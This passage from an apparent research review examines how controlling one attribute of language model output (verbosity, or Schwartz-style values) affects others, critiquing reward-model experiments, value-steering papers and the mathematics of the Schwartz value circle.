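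Helpfulness still fell unevenly as length decreased. With repetition restricted, lowering w from 0.8 to 0.6 cut length by 30% and helpfulness by 0.023. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.1 cut length by another two thirds and helpfulness by 0.108.

These word counts don't depend on the scorer, but the helpfulness figures come from ArmoRM alone. If ArmoRM overrates long answers, brevity reduces helpfulness less than these figures suggest. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and a further experiment shows that results can be unstable. Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the concision reward using only pairs in which the more helpful response was also the less verbose one. With the 2,048-token limit, this worked well, producing answers of 109 to 195 words with helpfulness scores of 0.69 to 0.70. With the 512-token limit, the same method produced answers of 595 to 756 words that were less helpful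 than the reference. This may be because the 512-token version had only about 900 such pairs, while the 2,048-token version had about 3,500, but it is impossible to tell without repeated runs.

### How repetition upset the predictions

On HelpSteer, the measurements predicted the main results. Correctness and coherence had high correlations and low conflict rates, and they improved along with helpfulness. Concision had a conflict rate of 0.774 and traded off against helpfulness. The UltraFeedback attributes also had high correlations and fairly low conflict rates, but all three declined at every weight.

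Both measurements describe responses that existed before this training. The conflict rate comes from the rated responses in the dataset, and the correlation comes from reference answers that averaged 234 words on UltraFeedback. The trained UltraFeedback models averaged 599 to 972 words per answer, and about 90% or more of their answers repeated a sequence of four words. The two measurements therefore couldn't show how attributes would vary among the trained models' answers.

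The HelpSteer models for correctness and coherence stayed under 350 words, so the measurements still apply to them. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback correlate more strongly with length than HelpSteer's human ratings do, and that HelpSteer benefits from treating verbosity as a separate attribute. Raising the training limit to include longer examples shortened the HelpSteer models' answers but lengthened the UltraFeedback models'.

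Restricting repetition cut the UltraFeedback answers to between 270 and 397 words and brought most results into line with the predictions. At every weight, the models trained for honesty and for instruction-following now beat the reference on both helpfulness and their own attribute. Truthfulness remained below the reference, at 0.543 to 0.574 against 0.595. This could be a real trade-off, perhaps because longer answers leave more room for false claims, but confirming it would require a second scorer.

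Repetition also affects the verbosity results on HelpSteer. Before repetition was restricted, training towards more verbosity left helpfulness slightly below the reference at five of six weights. Afterwards, helpfulness was above the reference at all six, by 0.048 to 0.070. The comparison reversed because the models' scores rose a little and the reference's fell a little. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the restriction barely changed the HelpSteer scores, which is true of the averages.

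This reversal fits the conflict rate of 0.226 but not the correlation of −0.162, and repetition may explain that mismatch too. About 40% of the reference model's answers contained a repeated four-word sequence, and an answer that repeats itself is likely to score high on verbosity and low on helpfulness. Recalculating the correlation on the answers without repetition would test this.

### Newer models and accuracy

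Llama-2-7B and Alpaca-7B date from 2023, and answers have grown much longer since. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output length grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Recent experiments on shortening answers mostly use an instruction or a training penalty instead of a verbosity setting, but they often test accuracy directly rather than relying on a reward model's helpfulness scores.

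*Ready to Speak* (2026) comes closest to changing verbosity alone. It uses FaST, a method that learns a separate weight for each named feature of a response, to produce text that suits a speech synthesiser. On one dataset, FaST had learned a weight of −0.12 for conciseness, so it favoured wordy text. *Ready to Speak* reports that setting only this weight to zero made Qwen3-4B's answers notably shorter while preserving their score for suitability as speech. That score is a simple heuristic and doesn't measure helpfulness. The experiment also only removed the preference for wordy text and didn't add one for concise text. *Ready to Speak* cautions that too large a positive weight on conciseness might lower the suitability score.

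Pushing harder for brevity can do a lot of damage. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) added a conciseness term to the fine-tuning of smaller models for clinical reasoning, then tested them on 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions:

| Weight on conciseness | Reduction in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.8% |
| 0.25 | 72.8% | 44.0% |
| 0.50 | 74.1% | 31.9% |
| 1.00 | 74.5% | 4.6% |

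At the highest weight, most responses were only one or two tokens long. Average length hardly differed among the three weights, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the collapse in accuracy.

The same length instruction has very different effects on different models. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to give complete answers in about 200 words. Across 330 questions, this cut the number of tokens by 45% overall, but by 17.5% for Mistral-7B and 68.4% for Qwen2.5-3B. The average quality score given by a language model judge fell from 8.42 to 8.07 out of 10. The share of answers it marked incomplete rose from 14.7% to 22.0%, although it agreed poorly with a human reader about missing parts and tended to report too many.

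A word budget can also lengthen answers that were already short. When Alyosify and colleagues combined the instruction with a mechanism that makes the model more likely to stop at the end of a sentence, Mistral-7B's answers to maths questions grew from 183 tokens to 260. A budget sets a target length, as a setting does in level conditioning, so its effect depends on how long the answer would have been without it.

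It isn't obvious what a shortened answer should preserve. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) proposes that a method should count as reducing verbosity only if its answers keep more of the original content than truncating the original to the same length would. Alyosify and colleagues' combined method would probably fail this test, because it kept 37% and truncation kept 58%. Yet the judge gave their answers 8.04 and the truncated ones 6.46. A model that plans a short answer may choose different points from the ones that opened its long answer, which lowers the measured overlap even when the short answer serves the user better.

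The evidence on factual accuracy is mixed. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested the reliability of 17 models and found them sensitive to the wording of prompts. According to the news site DIGIT, Giskard, the testing company behind the *Phare* benchmark, reported that instructions to be concise made most of the models less factually reliable and lowered resistance to hallucination by 20% in the worst cases. This is plausible when a question rests on a false assumption, because correcting the assumption takes more words than going along with it.

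Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports the opposite. Limiting large models to brief answers, such as 50 words for a maths problem, raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points. But Hakim tested this on only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because small models had done better on them than large ones. On problems chosen partly for a model's failures, almost any change of prompt has more room to help than to hurt. Even within the chosen set, brevity didn't help large models catch up with small models on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, and asking for the answer alone reduced accuracy.

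The length of a reasoning model's response partly reflects the difficulty of the problem. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) trained reasoning models to prefer shorter responses and reduced average length by 30% to 60% without a significant loss of accuracy. Most of the reduction came from wrong responses, which had been much longer than correct ones, and shortening a response that would have been wrong anyway does not lower accuracy.

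Shortening the reasoning itself can hurt performance more. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5 models improved their score from 82.6 to 100 but used four to five times as many tokens. OpenAI offers reasoning effort and verbosity as separate settings, so a fair test of verbosity has to keep reasoning effort fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes the verbosity setting as a hint and recommends the high value for audits, teaching and hand-offs, which call for different content as well as more words.

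Developers can easily miss the side effects of a length limit. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant, Claude Code, to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained about Claude Code, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company withdrew the limit four days after releasing it. Anthropic doesn't name the test or describe the errors, and it attributes the harm to the limit in combination with other prompt changes.

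## What does Schwartz's theory predict when one value is raised?

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values predicts that a person who comes to care more about one value will also care more about similar values and less about opposed ones. Researchers had no such prediction for how ratings of verbosity and helpfulness would vary together, and had to collect the ratings to find out. If language models behaved as the theory says people do, which is a separate question, setting one value would shift the others in a known pattern.

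### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz presented the theory in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), with evidence from 20 countries. In this theory, a value is a broad goal that guides a person's choices in many situations. The table lists the ten values in order around the circle, so the last row (security) is next to the first (power).

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
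|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between the groups above and below |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and choice | Openness to change |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |
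| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |

Two values are compatible if they often lead to the same action, and opposed if they often lead to conflicting ones. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something the employee objects to. Complying serves conformity and security but goes against self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. A person who rates all three highly will often face this conflict. According to Schwartz, values form a circle because such conflicts lead most people to favour one side of it.

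A person can hold opposed values such as freedom and obedience at the same time, because nothing in their definitions rules it out. The link between them is therefore looser than the one in HelpSteer's guidelines, where repetition lowers coherence by definition. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues point out in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* that achievement and benevolence can go together, for example when someone wins money in a game for themselves and for others. Still, Schwartz (2022) considers some conflicts near-universal, including those between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism.

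The refined theory of Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divides the circle into 19 narrower values, which are meant to explain more than the original ten. Two of the new values, humility and face (protecting one's public image), lie on the borders between groups, as hedonism does.

### How well the circle holds

The evidence comes mostly from questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate how important several dozen items, such as "freedom", are as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (supremely important). In the later Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people and say how similar each person is to them. Researchers correlate the ratings across respondents and apply multidimensional scaling, which maps strongly correlated values close together. If the theory is right, the values form a circle on the map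 in the predicted order.

People's values usually fall in roughly the circular order that Schwartz's theory predicts. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports supporting evidence from 82 countries. But according to Bardi and colleagues, only one of the 40 samples that Schwartz examined in 1992 matched the ideal order perfectly. Judging the maps of these values also takes some interpretation, and multidimensional scaling, the method used to make them, itself tends to produce circles.

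Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, used a stricter test. They collected 318 correlation tables from 88 studies, covering about 251,000 people, and sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns. They then fitted each cluster with a model in which the correlation between two values falls as the angle between them grows.

Three clusters, with 151 of the 318 tables, fitted the model and came close to Schwartz's order. Two others, with 79 tables, clearly failed because the values fell into just two groups, with openness and self-enhancement on one side and conservation and self-transcendence on the other. One of the failing clusters was mostly Eastern European, but Eastern European samples also appeared in a cluster that came much closer to the circle, so region alone doesn't explain the failure. In a sixth cluster, the model fitted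 well statistically, but all ten values lay in the same half of the circle.

Even in the three clusters where the circular order held, opposed values were barely in conflict. The lowest correlation between values on opposite sides of the circle ranged from −0.20 to 0.04 in those clusters, and from −1.00 to 0.62 across all eight. A circular order requires only that opposed values have the lowest correlations, which needn't be negative.

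### From the circle to a response matrix

The theory orders the values around a circle but doesn't specify how much raising one changes the others. The simplest way to turn it into a response matrix is to space the ten values evenly, 36° apart, and assume that raising one value by a point changes each other value by the cosine of the angle between the two.

| Steps apart | Predicted change | Example: raising benevolence by 1 |
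|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | Benevolence |
| 1 | +0.81 | Universalism, tradition |
| 2 | +0.31 | Self-direction, conformity |
| 3 | −0.31 | Stimulation, security |
| 4 | −0.81 | Hedonism, power |
| 5 | −1 | Achievement |

Ten settings that worked this way would give the user much less control than they seem to. Let θⱼ be the angle of value j, and xⱼ the amount by which the user raises its setting. Because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, the total change in value i is

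Σⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) xⱼ = X cos θᵢ + Y sin θᵢ

where X = Σⱼ xⱼ cos θⱼ and Y = Σⱼ xⱼ sin θⱼ. Whatever the user does with the ten settings, the result depends only on the two numbers X and Y. In mathematical terms the matrix has rank two, so the ten settings have only two independent degrees of freedom.

Oddly, this means that raising universalism and tradition by 0.62 each has exactly the same effect as raising benevolence by 1. And raising universalism by 1 while keeping benevolence the same completely determines how the other eight values change. Self-direction and stimulation must rise by 1.62 and hedonism by 1, security and conformity must fall by 1.62, power and tradition must fall by 1, and achievement must stay the same.

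Raising all ten settings equally has no net effect on any value, because each value gets +1 from its own setting, −1 from the opposite value's setting, and amounts from the other eight that cancel out in pairs.

In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) similarly space the 19 refined values evenly around the circle for software that detects values in text. Since 19 is odd, no value has an exact opposite. Under the cosine rule, raising one value would give a predicted change of 0.95 in its neighbours and −0.99 in the two values farthest from it, and the matrix would still have rank two. Yeste and Rosso treat the circle as a mild preference and allow opposed values to appear together, because real texts can express conflicts and compromises.

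### Why the cosine is an idealisation

Steinmetz and colleagues note that Schwartz never claimed the values are evenly spaced. In his 1992 version, tradition and conformity lie in the same direction, with conformity nearer the centre. Uneven spacing would change the numbers in the matrix, and the effects of raising every setting equally might no longer cancel exactly. But the matrix would still have rank two, because the derivation works for any set of angles.

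Observed correlations are a bigger problem for the cosine rule. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, report the correlations among the ten values for 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. The 45 correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.57 and averaged 0.27, and all but one were positive.

A simple formula comes close to these figures:

correlation between values i and j = 0.3 + 0.3 × cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

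The first 0.3 represents a general tendency to rate all values high or all values low, and the second is the contribution of the circle. The remaining 0.4 of each value's variance is either specific to that value or measurement error. If the values are evenly spaced around the circle, the formula gives correlations from 0 to 0.54, with an average of 0.27. It also implies that the strongest single pattern in the ratings accounts for 34% of their variance, which is what Borg and Bardi found. This is only a rough illustration, since many other formulas could match the same few numbers.

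A matrix with this much separate variance has rank ten, so values that varied this way would give the user more than two degrees of freedom. The separate variance is probably not all error, because Schwartz and colleagues report that each of the refined values has its own pattern of correlations with outside variables, and two numbers per person couldn't fully account for those patterns.

### How subtracting the mean creates negative correlations

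Value researchers often subtract each respondent's average rating from all of that person's ratings, which they call centring. Schwartz recommends it because people use rating scales differently, and because he believes that behaviour depends on the relative importance of values. The procedure has a side effect. Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so the sum has no variance. If there are k values and each centred score has variance v, then

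0 = k × v + k(k − 1) × average covariance

Dividing the average covariance by v gives the average correlation, which must be −1/(k − 1). This is −0.11 for ten values and −0.06 for nineteen. Ten columns of random numbers treated the same way would also have an average correlation of −0.11.

The next table applies centring to the rough formula for the European data:

| Steps apart | Cosine rule | Rough formula, raw | Rough formula, centred |
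|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 3 | −0.31 | 0.21 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.06 | −0.43 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| **Average over all pairs** | **−0.11** | **0.27** | **−0.11** |

Opposed values are uncorrelated in the raw scores, but after centring they seem to conflict strongly. Centring doesn't change the order of the correlations, so it didn't create the circular pattern. But the cosine rule has the same average correlation as the centred scores, −0.11, so a negative average is not evidence for the rule. Researchers need to check whether neighbouring values correlate above this average and opposed values below it.

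Centring can also change how values correlate with other traits. In the European data, the correlation between security and optimism was 0.02 before centring and −0.13 afterwards. Borg and Bardi argue that a person's average rating reflects more than a habit of using the scale, because some people may be guided by values more than others. People with higher average ratings were more likely to report a sense of direction in life, with a correlation of 0.22. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre.

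Centring a conditioned model's scores can make independent attributes look entangled. Suppose raising the benevolence setting by one step raises the benevolence score by 1 point and changes no other score. After centring across ten values, the centred benevolence score rises by 0.9 and each of the other nine falls by 0.1. Ranking the values has a similar effect, because one value can move up only if another moves down.

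### Differences between people and changes within one person

The correlations so far compare different people at one time, so they don't show what happens when one person's values change. Suppose that whenever a person comes to value security one point more, they value self-direction half a point less. Security and self-direction can still be positively correlated across people if some people rate everything much higher than others do. Two values might also be negatively correlated across people because different upbringings produce opposite values, even if a later change in one value would leave the others unchanged.

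Bardi and colleagues studied changes within people by measuring the values of four groups twice: 811 school students, nine months apart; 129 British university students, a year apart; another 119 British university students, three months apart; and 135 Australian adults, about two years apart. They subtracted each person's first scores from their second and tested whether the changes formed a circle.

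The order was close to Schwartz's in all four groups, but universalism and benevolence swapped places in three of them. In the three-month group, changes in hedonism and stimulation had a correlation of −0.26, although the two are neighbours. Two dimensions accounted for 33 to 36% of the variance in the changes. They would account for all of it under the cosine rule, and for about 20% if the values changed independently. Measurement error must explain some of the shortfall from 100%, but the studies don't show how much.

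Three of the studies used centred scores, and the fourth had people pick the most and least important values from short lists, so some values had to fall whenever others rose. As Bardi and colleagues reply, these methods don't determine which ones fall. A more serious limit is that nobody manipulated the values. An event such as starting university could have changed several of them directly, without one change causing another.

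Maio and colleagues avoided this problem by trying to raise one group of values at a time. They asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values, then showed most of them a made-up ranking, attributed to their fellow students, with the four values from one higher-order group at the top. The opposed group ranked no lower than the two unrelated ones, so students couldn't lower it just by copying the ranking. These students then read why their peers supposedly held the top values and wrote their own explanation. A control group did a memory task instead. Finally, the students ranked 16 different values, four from each group.

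The table shows how many places each group of values moved on average, after subtracting the change in the control group:

| | Self-transcendence promoted | Self-enhancement promoted | Openness promoted | Conservation promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-transcendence** | +2.40 | −2.43 | −0.24 | +0.27 |
| **Self-enhancement** | −2.35 | +2.58 | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| **Openness** | −0.31 | −0.06 | +2.22 | −2.35 |
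| **Conservation** | +0.33 | −0.36 | −1.81 | +2.69 |

This is in effect a response matrix for people, and it has the shape the theory predicts. The opposed group fell 82 to 98% as far as the promoted group rose, and none of the changes in the unrelated groups was statistically significant. Ranking alone can't explain this, because if the other three groups had shared the fall equally, each would have dropped by 0.7 to 0.9 places.

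However, we can't tell from ranks whether the students cared less about the opposed values. The ranks would look the same if they cared about those values as much as before, somewhat more about the unrelated values, and much more about the promoted ones. The students may also have answered like the kind of person they had just read about, and the researchers didn't check whether the change lasted beyond the session. Since the experiment compared four broad groups, it doesn't test the finer predictions of 0.81 and 0.31 for individual values.

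In four further experiments, which provide weaker evidence, Maio and colleagues used word exercises to remind students of certain values and then observed their behaviour. In one, students asked for a clean pen or used wipes sooner after exercises about security than after exercises about self-direction. In another, the researchers divided the number of quiz answers students wanted to learn more about by the number they didn't know. This ratio was 0.46 after self-direction exercises, 0.36 in the control group and 0.24 after security exercises. Both experiments had about 20 people per condition, and the two value conditions differed significantly from each other but not from the control. The results therefore don't show whether reminding students of one value suppressed behaviour linked to its opposite.

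The other two experiments showed clearer differences from the control, though not on every measure. Reminders of tradition made students less likely to rate themselves as having fewer faults than their peers, and reminders of stimulation made them more likely to do so, but neither affected how they rated their strengths. Reminders of achievement improved students' performance on word puzzles and made them less willing to help the experimenter, while reminders of benevolence had the opposite effects. None of the four experiments measured behaviour linked to unrelated values, so they tested only the conflict between values on opposite sides of the circle.

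## Do language models' values move as the circle predicts?

Language models' values follow the circle loosely at best, and the evidence comes mainly from models' activations. The directions that represent values there lie in something like Schwartz's order, and steering along one tends to strengthen neighbouring values more than opposed ones. There is little good evidence that the same happens when a user asks for a value in the prompt or developers fine-tune a model towards one. None of the experiments in this section trained a model to take a profile of value settings, so any conclusion about such a model has to be inferred from other ways of changing models' values.

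### Prompts and fine-tuning

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) tried to measure how much pushing a model towards or away from one value disturbs the others. They had a language model write 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. Schwartz's ten values contain 56 narrower ones, such as pleasure and social order. Each scene came with two actions for each narrower value, one expressing it and one suppressing it, which gave 264 × 56 × 2 = 29,568 items. In one scene, a stay-at-home father is making pancakes. Pouring on plenty of maple syrup and savoring it expresses hedonism, while going without his coffee to look after the children suppresses it.

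The model being tested rated each action on a five-point scale. Chen and Shen converted the ratings to scores from −1 to 1, reversed the sign for actions that suppressed the value, and averaged the scores for the narrow values to get a score for each of the ten broad values. They kept 9,002 items, from about 80 scenes, for testing.

They steered four models with text placed before the question. The text named a value, defined it, said whether to reinforce or suppress it, and gave two, four or eight example decisions. They also fine-tuned the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, and DPO. These methods change the model's input or its training and don't edit its activations directly.

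The first measure, gain, is the average change in the target value's score. The second, gain-normalised deviation, is the average change in another value divided by the size of the gain. If lowering power by 0.2 raises universalism by 0.1, the deviation for universalism is 0.5. The percentages in a response matrix are calculated the same way, so this measure would test the circle directly. But the results tables leave it out and contain a third measure instead, which works differently.

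For each test sample, let δ(u) be the change in value u after steering. Chen and Shen fill a coupling matrix R with the rank correlations between these changes:

R(u, w) = rank correlation, across samples, between δ(u) and δ(w)

An entry near 1 means that the samples in which u rose most are also the ones in which w rose most. The "tax" on a value is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in its row. For the whole system, the normalised tax is

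nVAT = √(sum of all squared entries of R / number of values)

The table gives the range of results across the three prompt lengths. "GPT" is GPT-4o-mini, "Gemini" is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "DeepSeek" is DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Target | Gain, DeepSeek | Gain, GPT | Gain, Gemini | Gain, Qwen | nVAT, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise security | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
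| Raise benevolence | 0.08 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| Raise universalism | −0.04 to 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.21 to 0.34 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Lower power | 0.06 to 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.22 to 0.26 | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| Lower hedonism | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.65 to 0.83 | 0.39 to 0.45 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| Lower stimulation | 0.35 to 0.55 | −0.18 to −0.11 | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.10 to 0.14 |

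As defined, gain should be negative when steering successfully lowers a value. But Chen and Shen treat positive numbers as successes throughout, so they presumably reversed the sign for the values they suppressed.

In the table, gains run from −0.18 to 0.83, while nVAT stays between 0.09 and 0.15 whatever the target and however well the steering worked. This seems hard to square with their conclusion that prompts with similar gains can carry very different taxes. GPT-4o-mini has the highest average nVAT for all four targets in the main experiments, including stimulation, where steering moved the value the wrong way. If nVAT measured the tax of changing a value, we would expect it to depend on how much the value changed.

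### Is the tax larger than chance?

The printed formula can't have produced these figures if R keeps its diagonal. Each value's changes correlate perfectly with themselves, so the ten diagonal entries are all 1, the sum of squares is at least 10, and nVAT is at least 1. Chen and Shen presumably left the diagonal out, as they do in their heatmaps. That leaves 90 entries, and

nVAT = √(90 × mean squared correlation / 10) = 3 × root-mean-square correlation

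An nVAT of 0.12 therefore means a typical correlation of about 0.04 between the changes in two values. If the changes followed the cosine rule exactly, nVAT would be 2.

Even a correlation of 0.04 could be real if it came from enough data, but in practice nVAT is above zero even when the values are unrelated, because squaring removes the signs and chance correlations add up instead of cancelling out. With N independent samples and no real links between values, a typical rank correlation is about 1/√(N − 1). This gives an nVAT of about 0.03 if the samples are the 9,002 items and about 0.34 if they are the 80 or so scenes. The reported values are well above 0.03 and well below 0.34.

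Chen and Shen don't give the number of samples behind R. Each action was written for a single narrow value, but their definition averages over all the narrow values within a value, which suggests that a sample is a whole scene. The results would then be far below chance, so their calculation must also differ from the printed formula in some way. For example, if they divided by 10 instead of √10, chance would give 0.11 with 80 scenes, almost exactly what they report. That may not be the explanation, but their published code should settle it.

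A second check, which doesn't depend on the number of samples or the scaling, is whether the tax falls mostly on a few values. Chen and Shen measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every value has the same tax and approaches 1 when one value has nearly all of it. If the 45 correlations were independent noise of equal size, the coefficient would average about 0.11 by a rough calculation. The 48 coefficients in their main prompting table average 0.12. This result gives no evidence against noise, but it doesn't prove that the correlations are noise, because real links could be spread just as evenly.

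The robustness tests don't rule out noise. Recalculating nVAT on random subsets containing 80% of the scenes changed it by only 0.01 to 0.02, but a sum of squared noise is also fairly stable. The missing control is to run the unsteered model twice, or steer it with examples unrelated to values, and calculate nVAT from the difference.

Suppose, though, that the correlations are real. They would still be an odd test of Schwartz's theory, for two reasons.

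First, a correlation misses any shift that is the same in every scene, because it depends on how the changes vary between scenes. If fine-tuning lowered power by 0.4 and raised universalism by 0.3 in every scene, that would be the trade-off the theory predicts, but R could not detect it.

Second, the tax on a value has no sign and doesn't identify which other values are involved. Chen and Shen say that it recovers the circle because values with a high tax sit together on it. They name conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours. But three values picked at random from ten will be neighbours about one time in 12, and the paper gives no test statistic for the fit. The cosine rule predicts that all ten values have the same tax, since each has the same arrangement of neighbours and opposites around it. A proper test would compare each entry of R with the angle between the corresponding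 two values.

The same three values come up repeatedly under different prompts, but this could still be noise. The changes for a given model are all measured from the same set of unsteered answers, so any chance pattern in those answers will reappear in every condition and may make the same values stand out each time.

The comparison of fine-tuning methods has a more basic problem. According to the text, SFT attains higher gain at a modest cost in tax, while DPO reaches comparable or higher gain at a steeper cost. These are the averages over the checkpoints that Chen and Shen saved during training:

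| Target | Gain, SFT | Gain, DPO | nVAT, SFT | nVAT, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower hedonism | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| Lower power | −0.011 | 0.093 | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| Raise security | −0.118 | −0.148 | 0.101 | 0.121 |
| Lower stimulation | 0.253 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.111 |

SFT did better than DPO only on stimulation and security, and neither method raised security; SFT's result was just less bad. On power, the target used to illustrate the claim, SFT's changes at six checkpoints ranged from −0.081 to 0.029 and DPO's from −0.005 to 0.125. One of the two SFT checkpoints that Chen and Shen mark as an efficient trade-off had moved power slightly in the wrong direction. DPO's tax was about 0.02 higher on power and security and the same on the other two targets.

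Some of the most useful evidence in the paper comes from a single example, set at a free health fair in a crowded community centre. Before steering, the model chose to guide families to the services and offer to watch their children. After a prompt that suppressed power, it avoided stepping in and left the families to manage alone. Power is nearly opposite benevolence on the circle, so lowering power should have made the model more helpful. Instead, the model seems to have treated taking charge and helping as the same thing. The example shows how setting a value could go wrong in a way the circle wouldn't predict, but not how often this happens, because Chen and Shen picked it for its large change.

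### Giving the model a role

Giving a model a role in its input can also change its values. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, gave two small chat models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, 125 invented roles, each with a name, a gender, a job and a personality type. In every role, the models answered yes-or-no questions from psychological questionnaires covering 17 dimensions. These include achievement and empathy, but also anxiety disorder and social cynicism, so they differ from Schwartz's ten values.

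The team also altered the models internally by multiplying one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time by 100. Combining 101 training roles (one of them blank) with 25 features gave 2,525 sets of scores. A standard algorithm then used these scores to infer a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each value to the values it appears to influence. The algorithm checks which correlations disappear once other values are held fixed.

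For comparison, Kang and colleagues wanted a graph of human values, and asked GPT-4o to draw one based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. They then tested both graphs on 25 new roles and new questions. If a graph is right, then when one value changes, the values downstream of it should change more often than the rest:

| Model and method | Inferred graph: downstream values that changed | Inferred graph: other values | GPT-4o's graph: downstream values that changed | GPT-4o's graph: other values |
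|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, internal features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, internal features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The inferred graph has some predictive power in every row. GPT-4o's graph has negative predictive power, because the values downstream in it changed less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from people's.

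This claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The human graph isn't based on measurements of people, and it includes several dimensions that Schwartz's theory makes no claims about. The theory also describes which values are compatible and which conflict, but not which cause which, so the causal arrows came from GPT-4o. The result shows only that a graph of human values generated by one language model didn't predict how two others would behave.

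The scoring also counts any difference from the blank role, up or down, as a change, although the circle's main prediction is about direction. Some values had as few as six or seven test questions, so one different answer was enough to count as a change. This may be why around half of the supposedly unaffected values changed too.

Roles affected an average of 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while the internal features affected only 4.3 and 4.2. Telling a model that it is an outgoing energy manager called Molly is relevant to many of its answers at once, so these results don't necessarily apply to input settings that target a single value. The roles may also break an assumption behind the causal graph, since a role that changes two values directly can make them look causally linked.

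Kang and colleagues also tried explicit instructions, which are much closer to a value setting, such as telling the model that it is inclined towards understanding and defining the term. On Gemma, the best internal feature was more effective than the instruction at raising a value and less effective at lowering it. On Llama, the reverse was true. Kang and colleagues prefer the internal features overall because they have smaller side effects, but they showed this only in comparison with roles. They compared the features with instructions only by their effects on the target value.

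### The circle inside the model

The strongest evidence for the circle comes from experiments on activations. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions that steer a model towards different values are arranged as Schwartz's theory says. They used the 19 values of the refined theory plus objectivity, and built a dataset of about 26,000 items, each with a question, an answer that reflects one value, and an answer that is neutral about it. Nearly all the items come from a collection of 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them.

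The team then built steering vectors for each value in seven ways, using 200 items per value. Four methods compare the model's activations on value-aligned and neutral answers. CAA adds the average difference to the activations, SAS does the same with sparse-autoencoder features, SphericalSteer rotates the activations towards that difference, and ODESteer moves them in small steps towards the value-aligned region. The other three methods look for a change that makes the value-aligned answer more likely. OPT and BiPO optimise a vector directly, while COLD-Steer estimates how one training step would change the activations.

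To compare the vectors with the theory, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 from each one, which removes anything the vectors have in common, such as a difference between human-written and machine-written answers. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, then the rank correlation between these 190 similarities and the ones the cosine rule predicts for 20 evenly spaced values. A correlation of 1 would mean that pairs of values closer together on the circle always have more similar vectors.

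| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (raw activations) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| *Compare activations* | | | |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| *Optimise behaviour* | | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
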